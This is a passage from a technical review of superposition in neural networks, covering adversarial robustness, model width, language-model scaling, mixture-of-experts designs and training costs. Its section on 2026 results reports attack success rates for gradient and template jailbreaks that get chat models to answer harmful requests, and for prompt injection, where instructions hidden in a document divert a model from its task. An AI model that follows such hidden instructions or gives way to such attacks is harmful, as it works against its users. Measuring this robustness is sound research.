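Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that superposition might cause adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in both directions, using a toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They first increased superposition by making the features rarer, and the models became more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability when the features formed opposing pairs. They then used adversarial training, which mixes adversarial inputs with ordinary ones. The resulting models represented fewer features per dimension, and the average interference between features was about half that of the ordinary models. They were also more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of features seems to matter as well as their number.

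Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled superposition through width instead. (This paper revises the 2025 version cited in the first section, on larger models encoding more features.) In their toy task, the network must pass evidence for several classes through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. The correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. Because the researchers knew this rule, they could check that an altered input still had the same correct answer.

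The researchers used only the class directions to calculate which small change should mislead the network most. The changes found by a standard search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, compared with about 0 for random changes. Changes that misled one network also misled another in 98% of cases when both had learned nearly the same arrangement of classes, but in only 5% when the arrangements were unrelated. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network made the class directions perpendicular, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

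The table shows the percentage of inputs that the network still classified correctly after an attack of fixed size.

| Width | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Extra width helps a lot if the number of classes stays about the same. Accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions. But a wider network with many more classes can be less robust. Accuracy fell from 75.8% with four classes in two dimensions to 59.0% with fifteen in five. At equal crowding, the wider network usually did better. The simple calculation above does not predict this, so width may have a further benefit in this task. However, both widths are tiny.

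### Overlap in image classifiers

Nobody can directly set the amount of superposition in a large trained network, so Gorton and Lewis tested only whether adversarial training affects superposition, not whether superposition affects robustness. They compared versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that had received different amounts of adversarial training. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the hidden vectors of the more robust versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but adversarial training might also remove variation that does not come from a few features at a time, which would make reconstruction easier too.

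In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) reached a different result with another measure. They calculate each dictionary entry's share of the total activation in a sparse autoencoder, then convert the shares into an effective number of features. Four entries count as 4 features if their shares are equal, but as about 1.2 if one has 97% and the other three have 1% each. They measure superposition as the effective number of features divided by the number of neurons.

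By this measure, adversarial training sometimes increased superposition while making networks more robust, on simple tasks where the network had plenty of capacity. On harder tasks, or in smaller networks, it reduced the number of features. The measure depends on how evenly a network uses its features and ignores the angles between them, so a rise does not prove that the features overlap more. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that robust networks must represent fewer features.

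Stevinson and colleagues trained 12-layer image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They measured the angles between class directions directly and used the overlap to predict how an attack would shift the scores of the eight classes other than the original and new answers. They then compared these predictions with the actual shifts.

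| Width of the narrow layer | Mean cosine similarity, ignoring sign | Correlation of predicted and actual shifts | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, blur, noise and similar | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

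In the narrowest layer, the overlap between classes predicted the side effects of an attack very well. For example, an attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also lowered its score for horse and raised its score for ship. Overlap predicted these effects much less well as the layer widened and the classes separated.

But the wider layers hardly improved robustness. Cosine similarity fell by about four-fifths, while accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 percentage points. Among images that the model had classified correctly beforehand, attacks succeeded on about 80% at a width of 2 and 85% at a width of 10. Stevinson and colleagues point out that accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose with ordinary accuracy, so low capacity alone does not explain the vulnerability to attack. Removing most of the overlap from one layer did not protect the model, because the other layers remained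 open to attack and an adversary needs only one weakness. The researchers therefore claim that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary.

### Crowded features in models with room to spare

A network can also crowd its features together when it has plenty of dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues removed the narrow layer, which left 384 dimensions for ten classes, and varied the weight decay. As they raised the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79, much as it did when they narrowed the layer.

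In Liu and colleagues' toy model, weight decay had the opposite effect, because the model dropped its rarer features. A classifier must distinguish all ten classes, so weight decay probably makes it use fewer dimensions instead. If large language models also leave many of their dimensions almost unused, widening them would reduce overlap by less than the 1/m law predicts.

Neurons can also be polysemantic when a network has enough dimensions for its features, as in the first section's example of rotated features. Bereska and colleagues list two other causes: accidents of training, and noise that encourages a network to store information redundantly.

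### Size and robustness in language models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran the largest study of this question, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They tested Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. They trained the models to classify text, for example as spam or not, and attacked them by adding a short string of tokens. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of previously correct answers that became wrong.

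Among Pythia models, the effect of size depended on the task. In judging whether film reviews were positive, attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was more vulnerable than one with 124 million. Size made no difference in comparing the lengths of two words. The Qwen2.5 models varied less. Size helped somewhat with film reviews and with judging which of two conversations was less harmful, but not with spam detection.

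Adversarial training improved robustness more reliably than increasing model size. On several tasks, five rounds with 1,000 examples each reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. On film reviews, a similar reduction through size alone required a model about 1,500 times as large. Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more compute in total because each round required more. They were also more robust when the adversarial string appeared in a slightly different position from the one used in training. When it appeared at the beginning of the text, training did not reliably protect models of any size.

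Howe and colleagues then found that, for every model size they studied, doubling the compute for adversarial training less than doubled the compute needed for a successful attack. The attacker therefore gained if both sides doubled their compute. This advantage was smaller for larger models. If the trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more compute than defending it, but that is an extrapolation from models with at most 12 billion parameters.

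### Results from 2026

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compares how often attacks make Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters answer harmful requests. Attacks that use the model's gradients succeeded 99%, 81% and 73% of the time, respectively. Attacks based on fixed templates, which take less compute, succeeded 99%, 98% and 94% of the time, so size gave little protection against them.

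Gradient attacks needed about twenty times as much compute to break the largest model's defences as to break the smallest's. But running the largest model once takes about fourteen times as much compute, so much of the difference comes from running the model rather than from greater resistance. Training mattered more than size here as well. Among versions of one 8-billion-parameter model, gradient attacks succeeded 100% of the time before post-training, 31% after its first stage and 54% after its last.

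Other results differ by task. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) examines models that search for documents. On one dataset, attack success fell from 25.1% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 11.0% for one with 8 billion, though the trend was not perfectly consistent across settings. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares 1-, 3- and 8-billion-parameter reward models, which score the answers of other models. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and attacks that inserted sentences into the text worked better against the larger models.

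*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) tests prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document divert a model from its task. Among the Qwen2.5 models that performed the ordinary task well, attack success rose with size to 47.0% at 7 billion parameters, then fell to 42.5% at 14 billion. The researchers stored the 14-billion-parameter model's weights at lower precision, which may have affected the comparison. Attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, so model family made more difference than doubling the size of the Qwen model.

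All of these models are far smaller than the most capable commercial ones. Among them, larger models are often somewhat more robust, but size alone is a poor predictor of robustness.

### Other explanations for weak and strong effects

A weak effect of size on adversarial robustness is compatible with the scaling argument if larger models use their extra width for new features. The overlap between pairs of features can then fall, and ordinary text can produce less noise, while the number of features per dimension and the worst-case interference stay the same. A larger model could also have less overlap but remain vulnerable because of its training data, post-training or some other weakness. The results therefore count only against the stronger claim that larger models have less interference in the worst case as well as on average.

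A strong effect would not confirm the argument either, because larger models differ in more than how much their features overlap. The largest Pythia model classified at least 95.5% of unaltered film reviews correctly, compared with 86.1% for the smallest, so it may have been harder to push into a wrong answer simply because it was better at the task. Accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, since it rose almost as much on the word-length task without any gain in robustness. Safety training is another possible cause. Larger Qwen2.5 models were consistently more robust in only one test, which required them to refuse harmful requests, and Howe and colleagues attribute that trend to larger models learning more from each safety-training example.

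*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) reports a benefit of size for a different kind of disturbance, wrong labels in the few worked examples of a task given to a model. The researchers tested 21 language models with 0.1 billion to 7 billion parameters, and those with more capacity generally tolerated more wrong labels. But a model can do this without its features overlapping less. It can weigh the correct examples against the wrong ones, or ignore the examples and rely on what it already knows, as the models seemed to do when judging sentiment.

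## What the argument implies for training larger models

Larger models predict better whether or not reduced interference is the reason, so developers can justify building them without the scaling argument. The reason matters when developers consider whether a cheaper method could improve prediction as much. If size helps by reducing interference, there may be other ways to reduce it. If it helps by making room for rare facts and skills, developers could supply those in other ways or do without them.

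### The long tail of internet text

Much of the text on the internet is about a few subjects, while a huge number of others appear only rarely. Suppose a billion features occur with frequencies proportional to 1/rank, roughly as words do. A model that represents the million most common features then covers about 68% of all occurrences, and one that represents two million covers about 71%. Each further doubling adds about 3 percentage points. A larger model therefore always has more to learn, but each gain of that size takes twice as many features as the one before.

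Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, measured how far into this tail models can answer questions correctly. The test has 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The hardest questions cover facts such as the research field of a computer scientist whose work has 10 to 50 citations. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count.

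Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. But on tests of reasoning, a model with 7 billion parameters in 2026 can match one with 70 billion from 2023. Li argues that better training can compress a method but not an arbitrary fact. If all one knows about a university is that it opened between 1500 and 2025, the exact year takes about nine bits to store. Models can store an estimated two to four bits per parameter, so a billion such dates would take at least 2 to 5 billion parameters.

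The way Li chose the questions probably exaggerates how regular the trend is. Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, which makes a steady rise with size more likely.

### Less interference or more features

A model may answer one of these questions incorrectly because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but interference from other facts kept the model from retrieving it. The two causes have different consequences for training.

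If extra width mainly reduces interference among features that smaller models already have, predictions should improve on all kinds of text, including text about common subjects. Other ways of reducing the resulting noise, such as adding layers that clean up feature readings, could then partly replace width. Findings about a small model's features should also mostly apply to larger models.

If extra width mainly lets a model represent new features, larger models should improve most on rare subjects, and interference may hardly fall. A developer who needs a model for one field could train a small one on the right data, or let it look up rare facts. A developer who wants a single model to cover every subject would have fewer alternatives to making it larger. Each larger model would also contain features that nobody had examined before.

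There is evidence that extra width both reduces interference and lets models learn more. The token vectors in the output matrix overlap less in wider models, and the wider OLMo models learned rare tasks that the narrower ones missed.

### The price of doubling the width

The fits to open models described earlier give a rough estimate of the compute needed for extra width. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters N grew as the width m to the power 2.52, so doubling the width takes about 5.7 times as many parameters. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so if the amount of data grows in proportion to N, doubling the width multiplies compute by about 33. With a width exponent of 0.91, the same doubling reduces the part of the loss that depends on size to about 53% of its previous value.

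The table extends this arithmetic to larger increases. These are extrapolations from fitted values, not measurements of what any company has spent.

| Increase in width | Parameters | Training compute | Size-dependent loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.7 times | 33 times | 53% |
| 4 times | 33 times | about 1,100 times | 28% |
| 10 times | about 330 times | about 110,000 times | 12% |

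Total loss falls by less than the last column suggests, because part of the loss comes from limited data and part is impossible to remove. The larger model also needs about 5.7 times as much compute for every token it processes, including after training.

*Training nGPT* (Loshchilov and Ginsburg, 2026) gives an idea of how training larger models affects total loss. It lists the losses of six standard Nvidia models that increase in both width and depth. From the smallest to the largest, the number of parameters in use at any one time multiplied by the number of training tokens rises about 175-fold, and loss on held-out text falls 26%, from 1.64 to 1.21.

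The same experiments ran short of data. The collection had about 500 billion unique tokens, but the largest model was trained on a trillion, so it was trained on most tokens at least twice. Loshchilov and Ginsburg found that a repeated token helps training less than a new one. Anyone who keeps doubling the width has to find 5.7 times as much text each time or accept a smaller gain.

The gains from reducing overlap between tokens may also end. According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, a news report on the work of Liu and colleagues, the power law should break down once a model is as wide as its vocabulary, because every token can then have its own dimension. By the same arithmetic, going from a width of 8,192 to a vocabulary of 50,000 would take about 95 times the parameters and 9,000 times the compute. That limit applies only to tokens,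 and nobody knows how many abstract features there are to represent.

### Changing the data instead of the model

Huang and colleagues suggest that making a rare task more common in the training data may be a more efficient way to teach it than enlarging the model.

The ranking of features by utility shows how this could work. In the earlier example, a rare task made up 8% of the examples, and a network of width 3 learned none of it. If the task's share rises to 11%, its first feature has a utility of 0.11, compared with 0.099 for the common task's third feature, and takes that feature's place. The unexplained part of the rare task falls from 100% to 39%, just as it would if the network had a fourth dimension. But the unexplained part of the common task rises from 17% to 24%, whereas a fourth dimension would have left it unchanged.

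In the experiments with invented biographies, a sixfold increase in parameters helped about as much as making each fact four times as common. There seems to be room to make facts more common, since Gu and colleagues note that over 95% of OLMo 2's pretraining tokens come from web pages and less than 5% from knowledge-dense sources.

However, the shares of a data mixture add up to 100%, so developers can only favour some tasks at the expense of others. They also have to know which tasks to favour, and much of the long tail consists of things that nobody has singled out.

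### Encouraging superposition

Liu and colleagues propose encouraging superposition to improve models without making them wider. In their toy model, networks with stronger superposition had lower losses at the same width. They point to nGPT, a transformer that keeps its hidden vectors and the rows of its weight matrices at length 1, and compare this constraint to the negative weight decay in their own experiments, which kept the model from dropping rare features.

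*nGPT* (Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) reported that its design needed 4 to 20 times fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy. In the newer experiments, the advantage over a modern baseline was smaller. At 30 billion parameters, nGPT reached the baseline's loss with about half as many tokens, and each model in the series ended with a loss about 3% lower. Training the largest model added about 6% overhead.

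It is unclear whether superposition has anything to do with this. Loshchilov and Ginsburg changed the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and several other things along with the normalisation, and they did not test most of the changes separately. One change to the optimiser accounted for a 15–20% saving in tokens. They suggest that normalisation helps by giving the learning-rate schedule more direct control over the size of each update, a mechanism that does not depend on how features overlap.

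The output matrix is an unlikely source of the improvement. Although nGPT gives every token's row a length of 1, it also learns a separate scale for each token, so it can still neglect a token by giving it a small scale. Loshchilov and Ginsburg point out that the length of a row acts as this scale in an ordinary transformer. Liu and colleagues' measurements also suggest that ordinary models already represent all their tokens, which leaves no dropped tokens for nGPT to recover. If extra superposition explains the faster training, it must be elsewhere in the network, and the Nvidia experiments did not test for it.

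### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models divide some of their layers into separate small networks, called experts, to add parameters without a matching rise in compute. For each token, a component called the router picks a few experts to use. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore have many parameters in total but use only a small fraction of them for each token.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, adapted the toy model of Elhage and colleagues to mixture-of-experts models. They compared an ordinary, or dense, model with 100 features and 20 dimensions to versions that split the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Models with more experts represented fewer features per dimension, and features in different experts did not interfere with one another.

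The dense model had more superposition than the mixture-of-experts models, but it reconstructed its input more accurately, with a loss about 0.03 to 0.08 lower. The gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The mixture-of-experts models had less interference because they represented fewer features, so the lower interference did not make them better.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for a similar effect in language models. They trained sparse probes for 58 concepts on 12 models and found that a single neuron in an expert often identified a concept almost as well as a larger group of neurons. Single neurons in dense models did worse. OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses only 1 billion per token, did better than a dense OLMo model with 7 billion, so total parameter count can't explain the difference. Models that used a smaller share of their experts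 also did better.

The method favours mixture-of-experts models in two ways. Herbst and colleagues took the best result from any expert in any layer, which gave those models more chances to produce a good neuron. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sends to it. A neuron might respond to several unrelated things but look monosemantic because the router has filtered most of them out. This filtering may make the model easier to study, but it doesn't mean that the neuron itself has only one meaning.

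Experts also don't widen the hidden vector, which all the layers share. Nvidia's 30-billion-parameter model has a width of 2,048, half that of the dense Llama 2 7B. Extra experts add room inside layers, but later layers still read every feature from the same 2,048 dimensions. For the same number of active features, the √(k/m) formula predicts about 40% more read-out noise at this width than at 4,096.

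That extra capacity does seem to store facts. Among mixture-of-experts models, Li found that the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in factual accuracy, compared with 41% for the number of active parameters. Adding experts may therefore help a model learn more rare facts without much extra compute, even if it does little to reduce interference in the hidden vector.

### More layers

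Liu and Gore's formula for loss shows how extra layers compare with extra width. Suppose a model has the best ratio of width to depth, and its limited width contributes 2 to the loss while its limited depth contributes 1. If its parameters are quadrupled, using all the new ones for width reduces the total from 3 to 2, and using them all for layers reduces it to 2.25. Increasing width and depth by 59% each reduces it to 1.89. Growing both together is best, as Liu and colleagues recommend in their study of depth, but the losses from the other two options are not much higher.

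The researchers call the way current models use their layers "inefficient yet robust". As an example, they traced how Pythia-12b completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". An early group of layers retrieves information about the Space Needle, and a later group extracts the city. Within each group, the layers seem to do similar work and average out one another's errors. If so, extra layers would mostly enlarge these groups instead of adding new steps. They hope for designs in which layers build on one another more, and mention models that apply the same layers repeatedly. It is still unclear why layers become so similar. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) looks for the cause in attention, the mechanism that combines information from different tokens.

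Fahim and Karim make a different recommendation. In their fits, the best width grows as compute to the power 0.34 and the best depth only as compute to the power 0.12. Because parameters grow as width squared times depth, these exponents imply that N should grow as compute to the power 0.80 and data only as compute to the power 0.20. This is far from the equal growth assumed in the cost calculation, which is another reason for caution about their result.

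### Training a smaller model for longer

A developer can also keep the model small and train it on more data. The scaling law described earlier implies that this works only up to a point.

The exponents that Huang and colleagues use, 0.46 for parameters and 0.51 for data, can be used to estimate how much data and compute a smaller model would need to match a larger one. If the larger model's developers split their compute optimally between parameters and data, a model half the size could reach the same loss with 2.9 times the data and 1.4 times the training compute. A model a third of the size would need 13 times the data and 4.3 times the compute. Below about a quarter of the larger model's size, no amount of data would be enough. This limit depends heavily on the exponents, and would be about a ninth with the values of 0.35 and 0.30 that appear in Liu and colleagues' two papers.

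A model half the size costs about half as much to run, so if many people use it, the savings can cover the cost of the extra training. Developers already train models far beyond the point that minimises training compute. The Chinchilla researchers recommended about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas Nvidia trained its series on 320 to 420 tokens per active parameter.

A small model and a larger one with the same average loss may still have learned different things. According to the utility ranking, extra training helps a small network learn its highest-utility features more fully but does not add capacity for rarer ones. The small model could therefore do better on common text and worse on rare text.

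### How far frontier models still rely on size

Companies rarely disclose the sizes of their most capable models, so outsiders have to estimate them. Epoch AI (2025), in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, concludes that OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. Earlier generations of GPT had each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before.

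The explanation is that OpenAI shifted its effort to post-training, the stage that follows pretraining on large collections of text. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could spend $20 million on pretraining instead of $200 million, with $2 million going to post-training in both cases. The factor of ten is a rough estimate that depends on the benchmark.

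Competition may have mattered too. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time and experiments.

A company can make its final training run smaller without using less compute overall. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

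Epoch AI also expected the shift to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% to 100% of pretraining compute in eight months, and any further increase would add substantially to total training compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless good data or training tasks ran short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there seems to be no public estimate of the compute used to train it or the year's other closed frontier models.

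Li estimated the sizes of closed models in April 2026 from how many obscure facts they could reproduce, and concluded that several are plausibly larger than the largest open model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of three. Even an exact parameter count would not be enough to determine a model's width, especially if the model uses a mixture of experts.

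### The case for more scaling and the case against width

People who expect scaling to continue argue that it never stopped working. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5, which by tmychow's account used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, did at least as well as the trend predicts. Most frontier models have been smaller than GPT-4 because researchers found cheaper ways to improve them. However, OpenAI's methods probably also improved in the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, which may account for some of the gain.

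Li also argues for larger models, but on the grounds that knowledge of rare facts still rises with the number of parameters. Newer small models catch up with older large ones on many benchmarks, but this doesn't show that scaling is finished, because those benchmarks mostly test skills that better training can compress into a smaller model. The argument supports larger models for people who need knowledge of rare facts inside the model, though not necessarily wider ones, since mixture-of-experts layers can add parameters without adding width.

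Liu and colleagues think that scaling by width is near its limits because it is inefficient, though wider models are still possible. The arithmetic above supports them, since 33 times the compute cuts the size-dependent loss by slightly less than half. But their preferred alternative, stronger superposition, has not yet been tested in a language model with everything else held constant. The Decoder points out that stronger superposition would also make models harder to interpret, because more of their features would overlap. Liu and colleagues also caution that models with the same loss but different degrees of superposition may differ in how well they reason or respond to reinforcement learning.
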